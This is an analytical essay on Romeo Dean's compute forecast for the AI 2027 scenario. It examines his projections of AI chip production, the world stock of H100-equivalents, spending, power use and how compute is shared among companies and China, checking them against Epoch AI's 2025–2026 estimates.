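# Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027

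## What the forecast is and how its parts fit together

In *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean projects how much computing power, or "compute", will be available for artificial intelligence through December 2027. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and AI developers use it to train models, run them and do research. Dean estimates how many of these chips the world will have, which companies and countries will use them, and what the leading company could do with its share. He wrote the forecast as a background study for AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of AI more capable than any human.

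Dean studied computer science at Harvard for concurrent bachelor's and master's degrees, focusing on systems and hardware. While a student, he was a policy fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Before the fellowship, according to IAPS's *Romeo Dean*, he spent six months at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, forecasting the AI chip industry and government intervention. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. MATS, a research fellowship programme, describes his main work there as compute and security forecasting in its profile *Romeo Dean*.

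The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems able to do AI research. Those systems speed up the development of their successors, and by the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note that, at publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and their median estimates were somewhat later. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

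In July 2026 Dean and five colleagues followed AI 2027 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which argues for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on an international deal centred on the United States and China, and on making AI research public. Dean and his colleagues present it as a recommendation, whereas AI 2027 was a prediction.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a model consists almost entirely of these operations, so the size of a training run is measured by their total. AI 2027 estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dean assumes 16-bit numbers unless he says otherwise. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the same amount of chip time can yield 2 × 10²⁸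 FLOP at 16 bits or 4 × 10²⁸ at 8 bits.

Dean converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) because chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful. The H100 was Nvidia's widely used top chip in 2024, with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Its successor, the B200, is 2.5 times as fast in Dean's figures and counts as 2.5 H100e. He converts chips using total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure.

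Dean excludes slow chips. To count as "AI-relevant", a chip needs a performance score of at least 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's, and at least 4 per square millimetre of silicon, about a fifth of the H100's density. These thresholds are just below the scores of the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, and exclude ordinary computer processors.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, uses the same unit but compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The two methods agree as long as every chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. They give different counts when a new generation of chips gains more speed at 8 bits than at 16. Epoch AI also cautions that any such count is an imperfect proxy because it relies on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

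One known source of divergence is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. Dean assumes 40% utilisation for his headline training figures and 30% for the leading company's yearly budgets. For 2024, he uses about 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 20% for post-training, which shapes the model afterwards and relies increasingly on trial and error at set tasks. He uses only 10% for answering customers' requests.

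That last number is low mainly because of memory. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. The H100 reads about 3.6 terabytes a second in Dean's figures, so it can read a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters 72 times a second. That caps a single conversation at 72 tokens a second. If the only limit were arithmetic, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, the chip could produce 10,000. Operators narrow the gap by serving many conversations at once, since one reading of the parameters then yields a token for each. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, still tends to be the limit on running a model. Dean therefore uses a second unit, which compares chips by bandwidth, to work out how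 many AI researchers a company could run. The choice of unit matters because the specialised chip he imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s in processing speed and 200 in bandwidth.

The stock of compute is every usable AI chip at a given date, and annual production is what one year adds. Dean projects that factories will make 60 million H100e in 2027, which will bring the stock from 40 million to 100 million by the end of that year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is a growth rate for production, so it can't be compared directly with Dean's 2.25 times a year, which is a growth rate for the stock.

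### The chain of calculation

With these units, the main part of the forecast reduces to one multiplication:

Computation spent on a task = world stock × the company's share × the fraction spent on the task × peak speed per H100e × utilisation × time

For example, Dean puts the world stock in March 2025 at 10 million H100e. A leading company with 5% of that has 500,000. If it uses 40% of those for training, it has the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 30% utilisation, the actual speed is 6 × 10¹⁹. Over a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the company could put roughly 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP into training, about 95 times what GPT-4 took. Dean also makes a second assumption of 40% utilisation, which would raise the total by a third, to 2.5 × 10²⁷.

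His own total for 2025 is higher because the company keeps adding chips. He estimates that it uses an average of 1 million H100e over the year, or about 10²⁸ FLOP for all purposes and 4 × 10²⁷ for training. He uses the same chain of calculations for the scenario's training runs, Agent-0 to Agent-4, with separate dates and inputs for each.

Most of the growth comes from the first two factors. Dean forecasts that the world stock will grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it about 1.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these give 3.4 times a year, or a factor of 39 over the three years from December 2024 to December 2027. Dean rounds this to 40, and also gets 40 by multiplying a tenfold rise in the stock by a fourfold rise in the share.

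The "40x" figure is rounded and is best read as the top of a range, though the differences don't change the picture much. A share that grows 1.5 times a year rises 3.4-fold in three years, a little short of four. For the training runs, Dean uses 1.4 times a year, which would lower the total to about 31x. His section on distribution gives a range of 20x to 40x for the leading companies. The starting date also matters. He measures the tenfold rise in the stock from March 2025, and growth of 3.4 times a year from that month would reach only 29x by the end of 2027.

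Small errors in the yearly growth rates change the leading company's projected compute substantially. If the stock doubled each year and the company's share of it grew by a factor of 1.3, both rates would be only a little over a tenth below Dean's, but the company would end up with 18 times its starting compute, less than half of what he projects. The share is less certain than the stock because it depends on how a few companies fare. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, which supports a rising share, though it considered the evidence too thin for a stable trend line.

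### How far each part depends on the scenario

Dean labels each of the supplement's five sections with his confidence in it. In his summary, he also says which sections depend on the events of AI 2027.

| Section | What Dean estimates | His label | Dependence on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Production | World stock of AI chips | Uncertain but informed | Relatively independent |
| 2. Distribution | Who owns and who uses the chips | Uncertain but informed, from limited public information | Relatively independent |
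| 3. Usage | How the leading company divides its compute | Exploratory; a best guess | Far more conditional |
| 4. Research automation | Number and speed of AI researchers | Uncertain but informed | Far more conditional |
| 5. Industry metrics | Training runs, costs, revenue and power | Uncertain but informed | Far more conditional |

In the last two rows, Dean calls the same work informed and also conditional on a story. Both can be true because the label "informed" describes the method and the public evidence behind it, while the remark in the summary is about the premises. In Section 4 he works out how fast a model of a given size would run on a chip with a given memory, which an engineer can check. But the calculation starts from the 6% of its compute that the company gives to automated research, a figure from Section 3 and so a best guess. It also assumes that the company's most capable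 model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human, and only the scenario gives a reason to expect that.

Section 5 has a similar weakness. Dean estimates the size of each training run by multiplying the compute stock, the company's share of it and the fraction the company uses for training, and that fraction again comes from Section 3. Each estimate is only as well supported as its weakest input, so calling the later ones "informed" overstates their support.

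The first two sections also depend partly on the scenario, so "relatively independent" is fair for Section 1 but somewhat overstated for Section 2. In Section 1, Dean expects AI systems to help design chips in 2027, so he raises that year's average chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's performance for its size. The effect is small, since without it production in 2027 would be about 55 million H100e instead of 60 million, and the final stock would be about 95 million. The distribution of chips in Section 2 depends more on the scenario. The 15 to 20% share that he gives the largest developers by the end of 2027 assumes fast-growing revenue from AI. He also assumes that the technology giants and China will shift towards AGI development, his term for building frontier general-purpose AI. Google, for example, goes from using about 30% of its compute for that work to 90%.

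The forecast's reliability also varies by date. In a passage of the scenario that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows". Through 2026 they mostly extended existing trends, and from 2027 they adjusted the trends upwards to account for AI speeding up AI research. The firmest numbers in Dean's forecast are therefore the world compute stocks for 2025 and 2026, and the weakest are those for compute within one company in late 2027.

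A reader who doubts the scenario can still use the chip projection. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work to estimate the world's AI compute up to 2031 and how much of it each region will hold. If the world does have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, that will be very little evidence that a company can run a million superintelligent researchers on 6% of its share, because running them takes software as well as chips.

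The chip forecast could hold without superintelligence, but it would be unlikely to hold if AI revenue fell short of expectations for long, because someone has to pay for the hardware. Dean's projection implies that spending on AI data centres will rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027, and he expects demand from developers with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars to drive it.

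## Estimating how many AI chips the world will have

Dean forecasts the world's stock of AI compute from two growth rates. He expects the average AI chip to become 1.35 times as fast each year for a given area of silicon, and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Together, these increase annual production of compute by a factor of about 2.2 each year. The stock grows at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.25 a year, because most of the chips in use at any time are recent.

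### Faster chips

Dean takes the 1.35 from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, then checks it against Nvidia's plans. The B200, part of the Blackwell generation, is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. For Rubin, the next generation, he projects a further gain of about 2.4 times, to 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. He builds that gain from a chip 1.2 times as large, a factor of 1.7 from a finer manufacturing process, and 1.1 from other improvements, though these multiply to only 2.24. He bases the 1.1 on the B200, which has twice the H100's area on the same class of process, so other changes must have contributed a factor of 1.25 to its speed. He lowers this to 1.1 for Rubin because he expects less of that kind of tuning when the process itself changes.

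A larger chip uses up more of a factory's output, so Dean compares chips by speed per unit of area. Rubin is 6 times as fast as the H100 and has 2.4 times the area, which makes it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area (6 ÷ 2.4) after three years. Growth of 1.35 times a year gives almost the same figure, 2.46. Using 2.24 for the Rubin step would lower the yearly rate only to 1.33.

He then assumes that the average chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best. By his estimate, Nvidia supplied about 60% of new AI compute in 2023 and 2024. Its rivals also depend on many of the same advances. Google's TPUs, for example, rely on the manufacturing processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

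### More chips

Making an AI chip takes a processor, fast memory, and a way of joining the two. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of these, so Dean estimates each one separately. He bases his estimates mainly on TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest maker of this memory, because they have about 90% and 60% of their respective markets.

Processors start as wafers, discs of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. Dean estimates that TSMC produced 2.5 million wafers in 2023 on its two most advanced families of processes, N5 and N3. Each wafer yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100, so this was enough for 70 million. AI chips used the equivalent of about 2 million, or 3%, and some reports said the factories were running at only 70% of capacity. Dean forecasts that by 2027 factories will make the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips, which is 36% of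 the 2023 capacity. If TSMC also expands by 15% a year, as he expects, the share falls to about 20%. He concludes that wafer supply is very unlikely to limit AI chip production before the end of 2027.

After that, he expects wafers to become the limit and annual growth in chip output to fall from 1.65x to about 1.25x. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, the compute made each year would then grow 1.7x. Based on his own figures, the limit may come later. If AI chips use 20% of the two lines in 2027, and their output keeps growing 1.65x a year while the lines' capacity grows 15%, AI chips would take about four more years to fill the lines. The limit would come sooner if phone and computer makers keep their share of the lines, or if AI chip production is concentrated on N3, the newer process.

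Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and AI chips use most of the capacity. TSMC reportedly expanded that capacity by a factor of 2.5 from 2023 to 2024, then announced growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean thinks TSMC will exceed that plan and double capacity each year. He divides this growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, so a larger fraction fail and the lines need refitting. This gives 1.67, which he states as 1.65.

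The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. Dean estimates its growth in almost the same way as packaging's. Producers expanded capacity by a factor of 2.5 in 2024, and SK Hynix projected growth of 1.6 times a year from then on. Dean again assumes capacity will double each year, then divides by 1.2 because stacks are growing from 8 layers to 12 and 16. Packaging and memory therefore both allow chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year.

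The forecast is very sensitive to the assumption that both industries would outdo their own plans. If they expanded by a factor of only 1.6 a year and the added difficulty still divided that growth factor by 1.2, chip output would grow by a factor of 1.33 a year. Production in 2027 would then be about 31 million H100e instead of 60 million, and the stock at the end of that year would be about 65 million. If they instead doubled every year and the added difficulty didn't slow growth, production in 2027 would be over 100 million H100e.

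Dean also treats growth in memory output as growth in chips, which is right only if each unit of chip area keeps needing the same amount of memory. The hardware he lists suggests it will need more. The H100 has about 90 gigabytes, and the Ultra version of Rubin, which he places in 2027, has 768. Even if the Ultra has twice the silicon of the ordinary Rubin, it has 1.8 times as much memory per unit of area as the H100. Memory could therefore be a tighter limit than packaging, though Dean's model uses the same growth rate for both.

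### From yearly output to the world stock

Dean starts from the number of chips shipped in 2024. He estimates that Nvidia shipped about 3 million H100e, because its ten largest buyers took 1.8 million and made up roughly 60% of its sales. Google, Amazon, AMD and others add about 2 million. As a check, he compares Nvidia's share of these chips with its share of spending, and the two are similar. Nvidia had $100 billion of chip revenue, out of the roughly $180 billion that he thinks the world spent on AI chips that year.

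| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute made (millions of H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Hardware cost per H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
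| Power needed by AI data centres | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The third row is the product of the first two: 9 × 1.22 is 11, 16 × 1.64 is 26 (Dean has 25), and 25 × 2.4 is 60. Adding each year's output to the previous stock gives totals of 19.5, 43 and 100 million. The first two totals are slightly above Dean's 18 and 40 million, partly because he assumes chips are usable for only about four years.

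The cost per H100e covers servers and networking, while the spending row also includes buildings, cooling and power equipment. In 2027, 60 million H100e at $15,000 each cost $900 billion, which leaves $100 billion of the $1 trillion total for everything else. That seems too little for a year in which data centres need another 33 GW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres uses about $30 billion per gigawatt of total capacity, so 33 GW would cost about $990 billion. This is close to Dean's total, but about a third of Epoch AI's figure is for construction and land, compared with a tenth of Dean's.

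Dean expects each new H100e to need 550 watts of power in 2027, down from 750 in 2025. At that rate, the 60 million made in 2027 would add 33 GW to the 29 GW already in use, for a total of 62 GW.

### What Epoch AI has measured

Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It estimated that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether chips take two quarters or one to go from sale to use. Dean's 18 million should be compared with the 20 million sold, because he builds his stock from shipments. The difference between those two figures isn't meaningful, since Epoch AI considers most of its estimates accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. As a forecast of chips that developers could use, 18 million was too high.

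Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's estimate nearly agree partly because Dean started with more chips and expected fewer to be added. Epoch AI found that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 7 million H100e at the end of 2024, against Dean's 8.5 million. Some of that gap exists because Epoch AI's data leave out chips from before 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. By Epoch AI's count, about 13 million H100e were added in 2025, while Dean expected 11 million. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit ratings probably matters less, since the two usually give the same count.

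For 2026, sales growth is the clearest guide. Josh You's rate is 2.5 times a year, slightly above the 2.2 to 2.4 times for yearly production in Dean's table. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that growth may have slowed since 2024, but that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Shipments of Google's chips have recently grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments in a single quarter to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, an increase Dean expected to take the whole industry a year, and the rest of the growth came from a switch to more powerful chips.

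If quarterly sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year from the 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, buyers will have about 49 million H100e by the end of 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 39 million will be running by then, close to Dean's forecast of 40 million.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), published by the trade publication Digitimes, implies a higher total. It reported that more than 60 large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which works out to 44 million worldwide. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the 44 million probably counts unfinished capacity as if it were running. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) put the world's operating total at 20.2 million at the end of March. Reaching 44 million by July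 would have required 24 million more in four months, almost twice what the industry sold in all of 2025.

Epoch AI's database gives a better recent figure. It lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The five largest have about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, and at that rate all 99 would have 17 million. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 37 million H100e. The 90% interval for the coverage is 30% to 79%, so the total could be between 22 and 57 million. It would also be lower if the smaller sites have older chips. Epoch AI bases its coverage estimate on chip sales, so this total is mostly a check on the sum above and only weakly independent evidence for it.

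How long chips wait before use is the least certain part of the comparison. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of that year. Nvidia can also record a sale before a data centre operator has received anything. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimates that more than $200 billion worth of chips have not yet been installed. Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but his figure is plausible. At Dean's 2026 price of $20,000 per H100e, $200 billion would buy 10 million H100e, roughly the number sold in the first half of 2026. A delay of about six months would leave about 31 million H100e running at the end of the year.

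### Spending and power

AI capital spending has grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast $600 billion for 2026 and did not have spending reach $1 trillion until 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it was approaching $1 trillion a year. The gap is too large to be explained by the fact that an annual rate late in a growing year is higher than the year's total. Chip sales have been only somewhat higher than he forecast, so buyers seem to be paying more for each unit of compute than he assumed, or paying earlier for unfinished sites.

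It is less clear whether spending can keep rising. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow or draw on savings. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading developers getting more compute.

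Dean's power figures are the weakest part of the production model. Europe 2031 put the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, twice the 15 GW he gave for 2025. The main reason seems to be that he underestimated the power each unit of compute needs. His totals for 2025 imply 830 watts per H100e. When Epoch AI first published a world total, of more than 15 million H100e, it estimated that the chips alone would draw over 10 GW, or about 670 watts per H100e. A data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips because of servers, networking and cooling, which brings the figure to about 1,300 watts.

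The difference persists in late 2026. Epoch AI's 99 sites need 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads. Dividing that by the same 46% gives about 44 GW for the world, compared with Dean's 29 GW. If his power estimate for 2027 is too low by the same proportion, 100 million H100e will need about 94 GW instead of 62 GW. Power would then be a more serious obstacle to his chip forecast than he allowed for.

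### The bottlenecks of 2026 and the arrival of Rubin

Chips were scarce throughout 2026. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30% by May, and in November its topic page *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. Europe 2031 judged that the supply chain was running near capacity and named memory and packaging among the limits. This fits Dean's expectation, although none of it shows whether memory or packaging was the tighter limit.

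Wafer supply has become more of a concern than the 3% share in 2023 suggested. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, reports a share of revenue, which differs from a share of wafers because AI chips are expensive and TSMC also charges for packaging them. Even so, AI is a large customer competing for TSMC's capacity well before 2028.

Dean's model counts a chip as available once a factory has made it, so it leaves out any wait for a data centre with electricity. Some developers shorten that wait by generating electricity on site and connecting to the grid later.

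Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived roughly when Dean expected. He had forecast mass production in late 2026, and Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had recently started shipping them. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its financial quarter in July, so Rubin contributes little to the 2026 total. Whether the 2.4 in Dean's table for 2027 proves accurate depends on how fast Nvidia can increase production.

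### How Europe 2031 changed the model

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, uses Dean's general method of projecting growth from past trends and supply limits, but measures compute in gigawatts and assumes slower growth. It forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, compared with the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast of 435 GW by 2030. It projects that compute growth will fall from 3.4 times a year in the past to 2.2 in 2026 and 1.25 by 2031. Dean also used a figure of 1.25, but only for growth in the number of chips, before adding gains in chip speed.

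The main reason for the change is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on wafers. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, Europe 2031 assumes about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Europe 2031 allocates half of that, 390 to 430 GW, to AI and treats this as a conservative ceiling.

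That ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that AI gets half of the EUV machines' output. About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so reaching the forecast requires roughly 340 GW of new capacity. If AI got 40% of the output, the machines would supply only 312 to 348 GW, and EUV capacity could keep the world from reaching even this reduced forecast.

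## Dividing the chips among companies and countries

Dean divides the world's AI chips twice, by owner and by user, because some of the leading developers rent nearly all their compute. He estimates that OpenAI used about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Microsoft owned most of those chips, and companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave owned the rest. Anthropic relied on Amazon in the same way.

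Dean estimates who owns the chips before working out who uses them, because the best public evidence is what large companies spend on hardware and users would be hard to list directly. He needs the second step because a list of owners would leave out both developers. Google and Meta are on both lists, but he counts only about 30% of their 2024 compute as AGI development. Most of the rest ran the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on their services.

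### From spending to chips

Dean estimates how many chips a company will buy in 2025 by multiplying its announced spending by the fraction he expects to go to AI servers, then dividing by a price per H100e. Microsoft announced $80 billion in spending. It spent 55% of its 2024 budget on AI servers, and Dean raises this to 70% for 2025, which gives $56 billion. At about $23,000 per H100e, that is enough to buy 2.4 million H100e.

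| | Announced for 2025 | Fraction for AI servers | Price per H100e | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | 54% | $22,000 | 1.6 million |
| xAI | $30 billion | all | $23,000 | 1.3 million |

Microsoft's total depends most on the price per H100e. Dean estimates that Microsoft paid $39,000 per H100e in 2024, and at that price $56 billion would buy only 1.4 million H100e. He has good reason to expect a large fall in price, since he estimates that a B200 costs $50,000, or $20,000 per H100e, compared with $40,000 for an H100. Keeping the fraction for AI servers at 55% would matter less, lowering Microsoft's total to 1.9 million.

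Together the five companies would buy 9.7 million of the 11 million H100e that Dean expects the world to produce in 2025, leaving 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else. By his figures, the five companies' share of production would rise from about 65% in 2024 to about 88% in 2025, so he has either overestimated their purchases or expects a very sudden drop in the share left for smaller buyers.

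### Shares at the end of 2027

Companies had not announced budgets for 2027, so Dean's shares for that year are judgements about which companies will have the money and motive to expand. In the table, the "used" columns for Google, Meta and China cover only AGI development. China's "owned" columns cover ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Amazon's share for 2024 is 100% minus the other shares.

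| | Owned, 2024 | Owned, 2027 | Used, 2024 | Used, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% | | |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% | | |
| Google | 21% | 18% | 6% | 16% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% | 2% | 12% |
| OpenAI, as the leading AI company | | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | | | 4% | 11% |
| China | 9% | 8% | 2–3% | 12% |
| Rest of the US | 18% | 9% | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% | 18% | 11% |

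In Dean's forecast, Microsoft and Amazon expand to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Google expands more slowly because it already has more chips than it needs for now, but it moves most of its chips to AGI development. Meta loses ground because Dean expects its mostly open models to earn less. The leading company starts building its own data centres in late 2026 and spends about $90 billion on them. At $15,000 per H100e, that buys 6 million H100e, or 6% of the world's stock. Smaller owners and users get crowded out.

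Dean contradicts himself about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He writes that it will own 9% of the world's compute and use exactly what it owns, but then gives its usage as 12%. The 9% is probably correct, because the owners' shares add up to exactly 100% with it, while the users' shares total several points more than 100% with the 12%. Dean also makes a smaller mistake about Meta, listing its 9% share as 7.5 million H100e when it should be 9 million.

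### What the companies had at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Dean published no complete list for that date, but his other figures imply one. For companies that own their chips, the implied figure is their 2024 holdings plus their 2025 purchases. For OpenAI, it is the 9% share he uses for the training run that began in mid-2025. The figure for Anthropic assumes that its share grew steadily from 4% to 11%.

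| | Implied by Dean's figures | Epoch AI's estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (used) | 1.6 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Anthropic (used) | 1.0 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| xAI (used) | 1.5 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Google (owned) | 4.0 million | about 5 million | |
| Meta (owned) | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | |

The OpenAI figure is the most important to the forecast and one of the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips. The total leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models under the Microsoft name, which could add about 25%. Epoch AI based its Anthropic figure partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW.

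Dean's figure for xAI was more than twice the actual number. To reach it, xAI needed to add 1.3 million H100e, but it added about 0.4 million. Dean had counted all of the $30 billion xAI had announced as spending on servers that year. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 H100e and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Dean had expected xAI to use all its chips itself.

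His figures for Google in 2027 also look doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a third of what Google owned. Dean's forecast requires AGI development to use 90% of Google's compute within two years. According to Epoch AI, Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year. Some of that is frontier AI work, since the cloud business also serves Google's own Gemini models to companies and rents chips to Anthropic. Even so, Google would have to give up much of its growing cloud business to reach 90%.

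The evidence on smaller owners is mixed. Epoch AI found that the five largest American data centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This fits Dean's expectation that smaller owners would be crowded out. But CoreWeave probably still owned more compute than xAI, and projects backed by governments outside the US made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That makes the drop from 9% to 5% that Dean forecast for the rest of the world look too steep.

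### How long the leaders' share can rise

OpenAI's share has matched Dean's forecast so far. Its 1.74 million H100e were about 9% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would give it 7 million H100e, or 14% of the roughly 49 million that buyers will have by the end of that year. Dean also uses 14% for the year starting in April 2026. For 2027, OpenAI's internal forecast is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. With as much compute per gigawatt as today's largest sites, 12 GW would support about 13 million H100e, and newer chips would raise that towards the 15 to 20 million in Dean's forecast.

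A company's share of the world's compute can't keep rising indefinitely, though, and Epoch AI argues that the limit is only a few years away. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. For both to quadruple every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

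One company could still reach a 20% share by the end of 2027 despite the limit, but the limit makes the forecast a poor guide to later years. In Dean's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AGI development would together have 47% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. If all three shares kept growing 1.5 times a year, they would add up to 106% by the end of 2029. A leading company can therefore get the fourfold gain from a rising share only about once. Extending Dean's 3.4x annual growth into 2029 or 2030 would count that gain again. It would be better to assume that the company's compute grows at the same rate as the world's. A leader could still grow faster by outbidding its rivals, as Anthropic did for xAI's chips, but those rivals would then have less compute.

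In AI 2027, AI transforms the economy, so someone who accepts the rest of the scenario has an answer to this. The limit is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the compute forecast without the scenario.

### China's share

Dean expects China to keep a roughly constant share of the world's AI compute, around 12%, and to bring almost all of it into a single national effort. For 2024, he starts with the 9% that China's four largest technology companies own and adds half of the compute in the "rest of the world" group, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies use it or smuggle the chips to China. This gives about 14%. For 2027, the same rule would give 8% plus half of 5%, or 10.5%, but he writes 13%. Chips smuggled to other Chinese buyers might explain the difference, though he gives no number for them. He then assigns 90% of the 13% to AGI development,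 or about 12% of the world's AI compute.

China's share depends on American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Dean assumes that the US will keep enforcing them poorly and that smuggling will continue. He also expects Chinese factories to produce large quantities of chips that are about three years behind Nvidia's.

Many readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that the US had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and that neither share would change much through 2027. It tentatively estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. In the scenario, China still stays only three to six months behind because it pools 10% of the world's compute,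 while the leading American company has 15 to 20%.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter objected that Dean had ignored China in his section on chip production. That section does largely leave China out, modeling Taiwanese processors and mostly South Korean memory. A reply pointed out that Dean had counted domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases when estimating China's share, and added that Huawei's new system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy.

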